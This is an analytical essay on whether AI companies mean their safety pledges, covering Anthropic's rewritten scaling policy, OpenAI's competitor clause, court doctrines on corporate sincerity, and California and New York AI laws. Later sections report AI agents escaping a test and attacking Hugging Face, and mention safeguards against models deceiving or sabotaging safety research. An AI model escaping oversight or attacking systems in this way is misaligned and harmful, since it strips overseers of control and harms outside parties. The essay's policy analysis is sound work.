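Anthropic announced its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite of the policy, on 24 February 2026, and it took effect the same day. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says Anthropic "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

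PC Gamer reported that Anthropic had dropped explicit references to pausing. But in version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic does promise delays in some cases involving a "highly capable" model. It defines this as a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

| Anthropic's position | What it undertakes |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
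| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To delay until it matches or exceeds their protection |
| A competitor with such a model cannot make that argument | No undertaking to delay |

The last row describes the case that worried Firm F's directors. Anthropic writes that this kind of situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

The company does take on other duties in that case. It must publish a "Risk Report" every three to six months. If it argues that its own models add little to the danger from other developers' models, the report must compare its safeguards with its competitors', set out the benefits of going ahead, and describe what the company has done to encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major part in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the report. Otherwise,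 the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve it without them.

Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are "not hard commitments". It has met some of them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October it completed an automated system for finding ways round its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons, nearly three months early. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the roadmap now includes a policy on the pace of AI development.

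Four smaller revisions followed by July 2026. One lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers, which gives people outside management a little more power. The changes to the thresholds are harder to assess. Version 3.0 set one threshold at models that could "significantly help" a capable team make new biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets it at models that can stand in for one of the world's few leading specialists. The new wording is more precise, but the threshold seems harder to reach.

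The company also redefined "highly capable", and both of its promises to delay apply only to highly capable models. A model can now qualify if the pace of AI progress doubles and automated research is a plausible cause. It would not qualify on this ground if AI tools only made up for a slowdown from other causes.

In April 2026, version 3.1 of the policy made explicit that Anthropic might pause even where it had not promised to. Under version 3.4, the company "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases. A company can keep a promise like that by discussing a pause and deciding against it. It can also do more than it has promised, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic delayed some work in late 2026. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written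 summary of a *Financial Times* report, adds that in November the company said it had activated part of the policy.

### Would pausing alone have helped?

In the post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, tests were often too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, but that did not show that they were dangerous, and more powerful models were available by the time a long laboratory study had finished. Second, American politics had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards by itself. Anthropic cites a report in which RAND, a research organisation, judges that the highest of its five levels of security is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies.

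The last reason is a good reason not to promise the safeguard, since success isn't up to Anthropic, but it isn't a reason to drop the pause. The old pledge covered the case where a model is dangerous and the safeguards aren't ready, and a company can always decide not to train or release a model. The ambiguity of the tests doesn't justify dropping the pause either. Anthropic had already dealt with it by taking precautions whenever it couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, and it could have continued to do so, though the burden would have grown.

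The case for the change therefore depends on the claim that pausing alone might make the world less safe. Anthropic argues that if one careful company stops while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful company will lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

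The argument against pausing alone is serious. Suppose Firm F pauses for a year and its two competitors don't. Some of its best safety researchers leave because they need to study the newest models. Its customers move to products with worse safeguards. Politicians who used to ask its advice ask the company that has overtaken it. When Firm F starts again, the most dangerous models in the world are no safer, and the firm has less influence over them.

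A pause can do some good even if no other company joins in. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If so, competitors would probably slow down somewhat if a leading company paused. He also accepts that a company can raise its competitors' standards to some extent without leading, though he thinks it has more influence if it leads. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as a reason to doubt that Anthropic needs to race. A pause might also supply some of the evidence that Anthropic complains of lacking. Ambiguous test scores are a weak case for regulation, but a company that gave up a year's sales because of them would be hard to ignore.

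Any company can also use this argument. Suppose five companies each have a model that adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe this year. Each can truthfully say that four points would remain if it stopped. If all five carry on for that reason, the public faces all five points of risk. Version 3.0 partly addresses this by requiring Anthropic to admit when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, but an admission lowers the risk only if somebody acts on it.

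Nobody knows how these effects balance out. Anthropic's argument is plausible enough for a careful company to believe, but a careless company could also adopt it because it is convenient.

### Could Anthropic have foreseen this?

Critics reply that competition between AI companies was already fierce in September 2023, and that a pledge to stop is meant to hold even when stopping hurts the company. Anthropic's own account partly supports them. The company writes that when it drew up the policy, it recognised that it would probably find the safeguards for some later thresholds difficult or impossible to achieve alone. It hoped that by the time those thresholds were reached, the world would see the dangers and governments would help to coordinate.

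Anthropic had some reason to hope that governments would hold other companies to the same standard, and has learnt since 2023 that they have not. But if it knew it was relying on governments, it could have written "we will pause, provided that governments are by then holding others to the same standard". People would have been less impressed, but they would have known what Anthropic intended.

The strength of this complaint depends on how people read the earlier versions. Someone who had found the footnote about competitors knew from late 2024 that Anthropic might lower its requirements if another company behaved recklessly. For that reader, version 3.0 made an existing exception the general rule. But most people did not read the footnotes, and Anthropic did little to remind them. Version 3.0 describes the previous policy as committing the company to keep risk at acceptable levels "without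 regard to" what other developers did.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (April 2026), the blogger thezvi credits Anthropic for announcing, before it had to break its promises, that it would not keep them. He still thinks it broke promises that people had relied on, and so made it harder for AI companies and governments to trust each other. Liberman's account of promising helps explain why notice might not be enough. On this account, someone who breaks a promise must make amends in some way, even with a good excuse, and owes more if the other person has relied on the promise or has already done their part. An engineer who turned down another job because Anthropic had pledged to pause has done her part, and so has a politician who argued that such pledges made a law less urgent. Even if a post explains the change to them, they don't get back what they gave up.

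### What kind of revision was it?

The evidence fits a lying promise least well. Anthropic says it developed new filters to meet the ASL-3 standard, and it adopted that standard in 2025 without being certain that it had to. Because the tests were ambiguous, a company that had never meant its policy could easily have justified not adopting the standard.

The timing is harder to interpret. Anthropic changed the policy before the situation it feared had arisen, as we would expect if it had honestly changed its mind. But two weeks earlier it had reported that it was becoming difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. The old policy was about to become more demanding, which is also when a company with weak resolve would want to drop it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* also notes that, on the day of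 the announcement, the US defence secretary gave Anthropic until the end of the week to relax its limits on military use. But that dispute concerned a different policy, and Anthropic's explanation of the new safety policy does not mention it.

Anthropic's record on giving notice was also mixed. Outsiders learnt of the change before Anthropic had relied on it, but only on the day it took effect, too late to influence it.

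The same blogger's second post, also titled *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the text that replaced the pledge "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". This is a little unfair, since Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations and must publish its reports and get its trustees to approve certain decisions. But the critic is right about what matters most, because nothing in the text stops the company from going ahead with a model it thinks is dangerous if a careless competitor is close. When the safety advocate Nathan Calvin made a similar complaint in October 2026, Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility, according to thezvi. Flexibility would also allow a company to be stricter than its old policy required, so it can't by itself explain why the minimum requirements had to be lowered.

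Anthropic most likely meant its pledge, but on a condition about competitors that it did not state prominently enough and later came to think more important. The people involved had also changed. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the new version, did not work at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. On the dispositional account, that doesn't excuse the company. A firm holds an aim of its own only if the aim can survive the arrival of new people, including a new executive who thinks the old approach was a mistake. Anthropic's procedures allowed that view to prevail, with the board's approval and after consulting the trustees. So the procedures had never disposed the company to pause, regardless of circumstances, for as long as the public might have assumed.

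### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI added a similar exception to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026), an article on an unsigned blog, describes it as a clause that lets OpenAI loosen its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. When it introduced the clause, OpenAI said it would loosen them only after confirming that the risks had changed, and only if it judged that doing so did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would publicly acknowledge any adjustment and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

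This is the more straightforward of the two pledges. OpenAI put the condition in the framework's text and explained it before claiming that anyone had met it. A reader in May 2025 could see that OpenAI had not promised to keep its requirements regardless of what its competitors did. The reader could fairly think the promise weak, but could not say that OpenAI had hidden the weakness. OpenAI has since begun to redraft the framework, and might keep, tighten or drop the clause.

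The clause also has a weakness that Anthropic's footnote shared. Standards can fall without any company being reckless, provided that each stays slightly ahead of the worst. If a competitor's safeguards stopped two attacks in ten, OpenAI could weaken its own until they stopped three in ten and still be the more careful company. A third developer with a similar clause could then point to both companies to justify weakening its own safeguards.

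### The same end by other means?

A company that replaces a useless safeguard with a better one changes the steps in its pledge but still pursues the pledge's goal. If Firm F keeps the same safeguard but decides to tolerate twice as many deaths, it has lowered the goal.

Anthropic's new reports and outside reviews serve the original goal by other means, and may serve it better than some of the rules they replaced. But the goal has also changed. In version 2.2, it was to keep the risks from Anthropic's models below an acceptable level. In version 3.0, it is to ensure that the models' benefits to the world at large outweigh their harms. Suppose a new model would bring forward a cure for a common cancer, but has a one in a hundred chance of causing a catastrophe that the company can't prevent. Releasing it might be consistent with the new goal, but it is hard to imagine readers of version 2.2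 calling that risk acceptable.

Anthropic can answer that its purpose was always a safer world, and that limiting the risk from its own models was only a means to it. If pausing alone does no good, it has given up a means that doesn't work. That may be what the company had in mind. But the old text led people to expect a limit on what Anthropic itself would do to them, and the new text removes that limit when a careless competitor is close. Anthropic therefore weakened its published goal for that case, even if its underlying purpose stayed the same.

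OpenAI's clause stays closer to its original purpose on paper, because any adjustment must leave the overall risk of severe harm much the same. But OpenAI would measure the change from a level of risk that its competitor had already raised. If the competitor's release raised the yearly chance of a disaster from one per cent to five, OpenAI could release a model that it would once have held back, as long as the total stayed near five. A company that still held the original purpose would restore its old requirements once the competitor had fixed its model. Anthropic's version 3.0 has a roughly similar rule, under which the duty to delay a highly capable model returns if the company regains a clear lead.

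## How do courts and regulators decide whether a company meant what it said?

Judges sometimes have to decide whether a company meant something, a question philosophers can leave open. The best-known American example is *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2014. Hobby Lobby, a chain of craft shops owned by the Green family, objected to a rule that employers' health insurance must cover contraception, because the Greens believe that life begins at conception and that four of the covered methods could destroy an embryo. The company asked for an exemption under the Religious Freedom Restoration Act, which forbids the federal government to substantially burden a person's exercise of religion unless doing so is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. The Court held, five to four, that the Act protects companies controlled by a few owners and that Hobby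 Lobby was entitled to its exemption.

The government had not disputed that the belief was sincere. But Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the majority, said in a footnote that a company would lose if it used a religious belief as a pretext for saving money. Future courts would therefore need a way to recognise a pretext.

### Signs that a court can check

Adams and Barmore argue in *Questioning Sincerity* that American courts already know how to judge sincerity, because they have spent decades doing it in cases involving prisoners, drug dealers and men who refused military service. Judges first look for a motive to lie. In one case, a couple prosecuted for dealing in marijuana said it was a sacrament of their church, but the evidence suggested they saw themselves as being in the marijuana business. Judges are also suspicious of a belief that appears only once there is something to gain from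 it. They are more inclined to believe someone who has suffered for his stated belief, such as a prisoner who endured more than three and a half years of medical confinement because of it.

Judges then compare the professed belief with the person's conduct. If a man claims a religious objection to broccoli but knowingly eats it every week, a court can doubt his sincerity without deciding whether eating broccoli is wrong. Adams and Barmore warn against relying too heavily on this comparison, since sincere believers also have lapses. For a company, they suggest looking at its public activities and, if doubts remain, at its internal records of how it made decisions.

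The evidence on motive supports Hobby Lobby's sincerity. Covering contraception would probably have cost it nothing, because insurers save money when fewer women become pregnant, whereas defying the rule could have brought fines of up to $475 million a year. Its conduct is also mostly consistent with its stated religious beliefs. It closes on Sundays, which loses it millions of dollars in sales, and refuses to sell alcohol. Rozeboom also cites its donations to religious charities. As counter-evidence, he notes that it smuggled historical artefacts out of Iraq for nearly a decade, which is hard to reconcile with the Biblical rule against theft.

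The smuggling shows that Hobby Lobby did not always follow its "Biblical principles" when buying things, but it has little to do with the company's beliefs about embryos. It is more relevant that Hobby Lobby's insurance had covered some of the disputed contraceptives before the company sued. The owners said they hadn't known. If so, they weren't hypocrites, but their ignorance is a weaker defence of the company. On the dispositional account, a company that objects to paying for certain drugs needs a way to notice when it pays for them, and Hobby Lobby apparently had none that worked.

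When courts test religious sincerity, they must respect a limit that does not apply to safety pledges. Chapman (2017), in *Adjudicating Religious Sincerity*, explains that since a 1944 case, American courts may ask whether someone really holds a religious belief, but not whether the belief is true. Chapman argues that courts therefore may not infer that a person is lying merely because the belief is implausible. Justice Robert Jackson doubted in 1944 that anybody could keep the two questions apart, and Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote in her *Hobby Lobby* dissent that courts should accept claims of religious belief. But no constitutional rule protects implausible claims about software. If Firm F said that a reviewer can reliably spot a plot to build a weapon after nineteen seconds on a conversation, a judge could treat the claim's absurdity as evidence that the firm never believed it.

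### The owners' religion or the company's

The majority in *Hobby Lobby* wrote that protecting companies protects the people who own and control them. That suggests the religion at stake belonged to the owners, the Green family, and that the company was only a means of exercising it. Because the owners were one family with shared beliefs, the Court didn't have to choose between the family's sincerity and the company's.

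*Whose Religion Matters in Corporate RFRA Claims After Burwell v. Hobby Lobby*, a comment in a Harvard law journal, argues that the Court's reasoning could also extend to the beliefs of managers and employees. Suppose that investors who do not share the Greens' faith buy Hobby Lobby but keep the family on to run it in the same way, because the family runs it well. The shops still close on Sundays, though no owner objects to Sunday trading. The comment argues that the company might still have a claim based on its managers' beliefs. Similarly, a bank with non-Muslim owners might have a claim based on the beliefs of its Muslim bankers if a new law forced them to publish interest rates. The Court had observed that companies can do nothing apart from the people who "own, run, and are employed by them".

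Even this more generous view depends on finding believers in or around the company. Rozeboom, who is discussing morality rather than law, would ask whether the religious principles guide the company's decisions, which they could do even if the people carrying out those decisions did not share them. The difference would matter a lot for an AI company with thousands of shareholders. Ginsburg asked how anyone would determine the religious scruples of a publicly traded company. The majority replied that such a company was unlikely to make a religious claim, so the courts still have no answer for companies of that kind.

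### Promises made in bad faith

Most companies that break a promise are only liable for breach of contract. But under the doctrine of promissory fraud, someone who makes a promise without intending to keep it has also lied, because a promise implies an intention to keep it, and they can owe damages for the lie. This implied intention is roughly what Searle calls the sincerity condition of a promise.

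*Edgington v Fitzmaurice*, an English case from 1885, applied the idea to a company. The directors invited the public to lend the company money, saying they would use it to improve the buildings, buy horses and vans, and expand the trade in fish. They wanted it to pay off pressing debts. They argued that a statement about future plans could not be a false statement of fact. Lord Justice Bowen answered that the state of a man's mind is as much a fact as the state of his digestion, and the court held the directors liable for deceit.

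A broken promise does not by itself prove promissory fraud. In *Tenzer v. Superscope* (1985), the Supreme Court of California required further evidence, such as that the promiser was insolvent when he made the promise, repudiated it almost immediately, never tried to perform it, or kept giving assurances after it was clear that he would not perform. Fraud depends on what the promiser intended when making the promise. If Firm F meant its pledge in March but changed its mind in September, it may have broken its word, but it did not commit promissory fraud.

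In *Insincere Promises* (2005), the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Gregory Klass argue that courts too readily assume that every promise conveys the same thing. Sometimes both parties to a business contract understand that the seller will either deliver the goods or pay compensation, so a seller who keeps both options open deceives nobody. More often, a promise conveys both that the promiser intends to perform and that performance is reasonably likely. Ayres and Klass would therefore extend liability beyond liars to some promisers who are careless about whether they will perform. They also argue that an insincere promise can wrong the other party even if the promiser keeps it, because it exposes that party to a risk it didn't agree to take.

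If Firm F never meant to hold back a dangerous model, it could be guilty of this even before it builds one. But anyone who sued would have to show that they relied on the pledge and lost something as a result, and most of the public did neither. An engineer who turned down a better-paid job because of the pledge would have a stronger case. Firm F's lawyers would point to the revision clause and argue that the firm never promised to keep the pledge unchanged.

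### What "we believe" commits a company to

Companies often prefer to state an opinion rather than a fact, and in *Omnicare* (2015) the Supreme Court considered when an opinion can mislead. Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, wrote in a share offering document that it believed its contracts with drug manufacturers and others complied with the law. The government later accused it of taking illegal payments from manufacturers, and pension funds that had bought the shares sued.

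Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the Supreme Court that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. But a company that says "we believe" is stating as fact that it holds the belief, and that statement is false if it doesn't. An opinion can also contain a factual claim about something else. For example, a television maker that says it believes its sets have the sharpest picture because they use a patented technology is also claiming that they use it.

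A company can mislead even with an opinion it sincerely holds. When a company gives an opinion on whether it is obeying the law, investors expect it to have looked into the question. If Omnicare had never consulted a lawyer, or had ignored its lawyers' advice, leaving that out could have made the opinion misleading. It would not have had to mention every doubt, such as those of one junior lawyer whose seniors had overruled him. This expectation is close to Eriksson's requirement of good grounds, but the Court treated it as something readers are entitled to assume from the statement, not as part of sincerity.

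*Omnicare* concerned a law on share sales, and Anthropic has now filed to sell shares to the public. If Anthropic says in its filing that it believes its safeguards are adequate, investors could sue over that opinion if the company did not hold it or left out what its own testers had found. A vague statement such as "we are deeply committed to safety" carries much less legal risk than a specific one such as "we test every model before release". In 2017, a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Hewlett-Packard, which had promoted its ethics code while its chief executive was breaking it. The judges thought such codes were inherently aspirational.

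### Whose mind counts in law

The investors in *Omnicare* did not claim that the company disbelieved its statement, so the Court did not have to decide whose belief would count as the company's. Other courts have had to decide this, and have used rules of attribution, which determine when a person's acts or knowledge count as the company's.

The traditional English rule looks for a senior person who is the company's "directing mind and will". It led to an odd result in *Tesco v Nattrass* (House of Lords, 1971). Tesco had advertised washing powder at a reduced price. One shop ran out of the reduced packets, an assistant put out full-price ones, and the manager failed to notice. The judges held that the manager of one shop among hundreds was not Tesco's directing mind, so they did not attribute his failure to the company, and it escaped conviction. Under this rule, the larger a company is and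 the more it delegates, the harder it is to convict. Firm F's false sentence about testing every model would count as an innocent mistake, because only the testers knew about the two exceptions.

American courts have sometimes treated a company as knowing everything its employees know between them. In 1987, a federal appeals court upheld the Bank of New England's conviction for failing to report large cash withdrawals. The customer had used several cheques at once, each for less than the $10,000 that triggered a report. The trial judge had told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting rules and a second employee knew another part, the bank knew both. The appeals court approved this instruction because companies divide knowledge among their staff, and a company should not be able to plead ignorance because of that division.

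Pooling what employees know can help establish what a company knew, but it works less well for establishing dishonesty. Combining what Firm F's testers know with what its policy officer knows does not show that anyone meant to deceive. In securities fraud cases, most American courts have therefore looked for an individual with a guilty mind among those who made or approved the statement. Judge Richard Posner accepted in 2008 that a plaintiff might not need to name that individual. He gave the example of General Motors announcing that it had sold a million sport utility vehicles in a year when it had sold none. Somebody senior enough to know the claim was false must have approved it.

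The Australian legal scholar Elise Bant has proposed a third approach, systems intentionality, which holds that a company shows what it intends through the systems of conduct, policies and practices it adopts and keeps using. She developed the idea partly in response to a public inquiry into Australian banks, which found that some had kept charging customers for financial advice after the customers had died. The banks tended to describe this as an administrative error. A computer took the fees, so it may be that no employee decided to charge dead customers. But Bant argues that using a fee system with no step for stopping the charges shows how the company means to treat its customers, especially if it leaves the system running after hearing complaints.

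The High Court of Australia considered a similar case in *Productivity Partners* (2024), about a private college whose students borrowed their fees from the government. The college recruited through agents, some of whom signed up people who had no use for the course or didn't understand that they were taking on a debt. To guard against this, its staff phoned new recruits to check that they wanted to enrol, and it withdrew inactive students before they became liable for the fees. When enrolments and profits fell, the college dropped both safeguards, though it knew the risks. The High Court unanimously upheld a finding that this was unconscionable conduct. It also upheld the finding against the acting chief executive at the time, because he knew the risks to students.

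The outcome fits Bant's theory because the college's wrongdoing lay in how it had redesigned its enrolment system. Separate judgments discussed her theory, but the court did not adopt it as the general rule for finding a company's state of mind. It did not need to, because a senior manager knew the important facts, which would have established a guilty mind under the older rule too. A harder test of the theory would be a company where nobody senior knew how the system worked.

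Under both systems intentionality and the dispositional account, a company's aims are found in its procedures, even if no employee shares them. But Bant asks whether a company is to blame for what its system did, while Rozeboom also asks whether the company's values guided what it said. In the case where Firm F's communications department copied a competitor's framework, a court following Bant would find nothing wrong with the firm's safety system, but on Rozeboom's account, publishing the framework was insincere.

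Both approaches have to distinguish what a system is for from what it makes likely. In the version where sales contracts fix Firm F's launch dates, its system is meant to launch products on time, even if they are dangerous. The firm does not exactly intend to release dangerous models, but a charge of insincere promising doesn't require proof that it wanted to cause harm. It is enough to show that Firm F had no intention of holding a dangerous model back, and its system leaves no room for such an intention.

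### What California and New York require

The newest AI laws mostly avoid the question of intention. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies its main duties to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million, as La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* explains. Such a developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone to make a biological weapon, review it every year, and follow it. If the developer makes an important change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and may not retaliate against employees who warn about catastrophic dangers.

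The law prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. It also prohibits large developers from making such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. Both prohibitions exempt a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances, so a company needs both sincerity and good grounds to use this defence. If Firm F's directors honestly announced that every model was safe, relying on a form that had room only for "pass" or "fail", they would have acted in good faith, but their statement might not have been reasonable.

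New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, after amendments, closely follows the Californian law. Lawfare notes that the Act also exempts companies with revenue below $500 million. It requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and forbids false statements. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and will have to deal with a new office in the state's financial regulator. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue there.

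Developers in both states write their own frameworks, so a developer with a weak framework can fully comply with the law. A regulator could fine Firm F for skipping a listed test, but probably couldn't fine a firm for failing to look for a danger that its framework never mentioned, so Firm T would face little risk of a penalty.

The White House accord of September 2026 has even less legal force. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as a "statement of principles" that companies follow voluntarily, so nobody can fine a signatory just for ignoring it. General laws against deceiving customers still apply to what companies say about it. A signatory that did nothing would probably be safe if it made no claims about its compliance, but it would take a legal risk by advertising controls it had never installed.

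### Anthropic's two documents

Before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. It kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document about what it thinks best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the risk that a model will commit sabotage or escape control. In the same announcement, Anthropic praised SB 53 for preventing companies from "quietly" abandoning such commitments once competition intensified.

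In criticism that thezvi reproduces, Nathan Calvin wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic was the first company to create a weaker alternative of this kind, and that the alternative contained no binding provisions on how the company uses unreleased models internally. This is a serious gap if he is right, because the AI agents that broke into other companies in 2026 did so during tests. SB 53 requires a framework to cover the risks of internal use, but a company can comply by describing how it assesses those risks, without committing to stop at any particular point.

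According to thezvi's summary, Dario Amodei defended both the separate framework and the rewritten policy as necessary for flexibility. He also listed Anthropic's support for SB 53 among the sacrifices it had made for safety, and said the company had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

There is a reasonable case for two documents. If every ambitious sentence in a voluntary policy could lead to a fine, a company's lawyers would cut them, and the public would know less about the company's aims. Anthropic also labelled each document clearly. It still can't legally lie about the voluntary policy, because SB 53 bans misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, whichever document those statements describe.

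But keeping the voluntary policy separate from the compliance framework does reduce what Anthropic risks by breaking its word. Skipping a step in the compliance framework would break SB 53, while skipping one that appears only in the voluntary policy probably would not, provided Anthropic admits it. Readers can therefore see which promises Anthropic was willing to be fined for breaking. The separation would have been easier to defend if Anthropic had put its firmest commitments in the compliance framework and only its hopes in the voluntary policy. But the pledge to pause, which was still supposed to be firm in late 2025, was in the voluntary policy. Anthropic openly rewrote that pledge two months later, though SB 53 would have let it do the same with a binding framework.

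### The first accusations

In February 2026, a watchdog called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model the company had treated as a high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not seem to have them in place. OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the model's safety report.

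OpenAI published the clarification alongside the model whose release depended on it, and a reader of the framework could not have known about it beforehand. OpenAI may well have intended this reading all along, but a company could reinterpret an inconvenient requirement in the same way to escape it. It is hard to tell from the text whether OpenAI did this. The company's internal discussions from before the model was ready would be much better evidence.

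California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under two older laws, against unfair competition and public nuisance. The case concerns the agents that escaped from a test in July and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, while failing to follow its internal policies. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents were getting out.

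For judging sincerity, ignoring a warning is very different from missing one. If senior people saw the warnings and went on promising constant oversight, they were lying under almost any theory. If the warnings sat in a log that nobody read, OpenAI would count as knowing only under a rule based on pooled knowledge or on the company's systems. Bonta seems to favour the second kind of explanation, since he blames "an internal culture" that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. This is a claim about how the company tends to act, so he will need evidence of how it made decisions over time, not just in one bad week in July.

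California's attorney general may not have to prove that OpenAI was insincere. Under the state's unfair competition law, a business practice can count as fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, whatever the business believed. OpenAI could lose this part of the case even if everyone there had sincerely trusted the safeguards. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that a company spokesman said the suit singled OpenAI out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. That may be a fair complaint about the state's choice of defendant, but it doesn't address whether OpenAI's assurances were accurate. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that no court has yet ruled on the claims.

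Florida had sued OpenAI in June over harm to ChatGPT users, and took a more traditional approach to the company's state of mind. PPC Land (2026) reports that the suit's ten counts include fraudulent misrepresentation, and that it names Sam Altman as a defendant alongside five OpenAI entities. The Florida Attorney General wants Altman held personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct". If the state can show what Altman knew, it will not need a theory of corporate minds. But that evidence might reveal little about what OpenAI would have done under a different leader.

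### When compliance is compulsory

Before 2026, no law required a company to follow its safety framework. If more insincere companies now comply to avoid fines and lawsuits, compliance is weaker evidence of sincerity, even from a company that is as sincere as before. Suppose that, without a legal requirement, nine in ten sincere companies would follow their frameworks, but only three in ten insincere ones would. An investor who thought Firm F equally likely to be either would raise her estimate that it was sincere from 50 to 75 per cent when she saw it comply. If the legal risk led three more of every ten insincere companies to comply, the same observation would raise her estimate only to 60 per cent.

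Compliance is weaker evidence of sincerity when a company fears the law. A fine of $1 million is 0.2 per cent of the yearly revenue of the smallest company that SB 53's main duties cover, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. Some insincere companies might pay it rather than delay a valuable model, so compliance when a breach would have been very profitable is still some evidence of sincerity. But companies may worry more about bad publicity and a long lawsuit than about the fine.

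The wording of a safety framework may now be better evidence of a company's sincerity than it was. When nobody could enforce these documents, writing "we will" carried no more legal risk than writing "we may". In California, a company that writes "we will" now takes on a legal duty it could have avoided by writing "we may", so an insincere company has more reason to choose the vaguer phrase.

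## What do costly decisions reveal about AI companies' commitments?

Choosing "we will" over "we may" in a Californian framework is informative because it exposes the company to a fine. Economists call a statement *cheap talk* if making it costs the speaker nothing, whether or not it is true. A chief executive's assurance to an interviewer that safety comes first is cheap talk, since a careless executive could say the same thing just as easily. A *costly signal* is an act that is informative because an insincere party would lose more than it gained by doing it. In 1973, the economist Michael Spence used this idea to explain why employers might value a degree that teaches nothing useful. If studying is harder for less able people, fewer of them will finish, so employers can still treat the degree as evidence of ability.

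A costly decision is evidence that a company cares about the public only if a company that cared only about money would be less likely to make it. Suppose that delaying a model for two months would cost a company $200 million in sales and bring it $120 million in goodwill. If the company cared only about money, it would release the model, because the delay would leave it $80 million worse off. If it also cared about the public, it might think the protection was worth $80 million, and wait. But suppose a scandal has just raised the value of looking careful to $250 million. The company would then delay in either case, so outsiders could not learn from the delay whether it cared about the public, even though it lost the same $200 million in sales.

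### How much one delay should change your mind

Outsiders can only roughly estimate how likely sincere and insincere companies are to make a costly decision, such as delaying a model. Suppose 200 companies, half of them sincere, each discover a danger in a new model, and 60 of the sincere companies and 30 of the insincere ones delay it. A company that delays is then 67 per cent likely to be sincere, up from 50 per cent. Publishing a safety framework is much weaker evidence. If 95 of the sincere companies and 90 of the insincere ones publish one, a company with a framework is only 51 per cent likely to be sincere.

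The odds from separate delays can be multiplied only if the decisions are independent, apart from the influence of the company's sincerity. If they are, and each delay doubles the odds that the company is sincere, three delays raise even odds to eight to one, or 89 per cent. But suppose a company decides once, after a scandal, whether to look careful, and this settles all three decisions. If a sincere company makes all three delays with probability 0.6 and an insincere one with probability 0.3, the three delays together only double the odds, and the probability of sincerity is 67 per cent. Further delays settled by the same decision would not raise it.

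The times a company did not delay are also evidence of whether it is sincere. If Firm F had ten independent chances to delay and delayed three times, it behaved much as an insincere company would. On the same figures, the probability that it is sincere is only 14 per cent, but someone who heard only about the three delays would put it at 89 per cent.

### OpenAI stops training

OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares the company's latest models for release. According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI also held off until 28 August on its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*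 gives Amodei's view that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so two weeks is a real loss.

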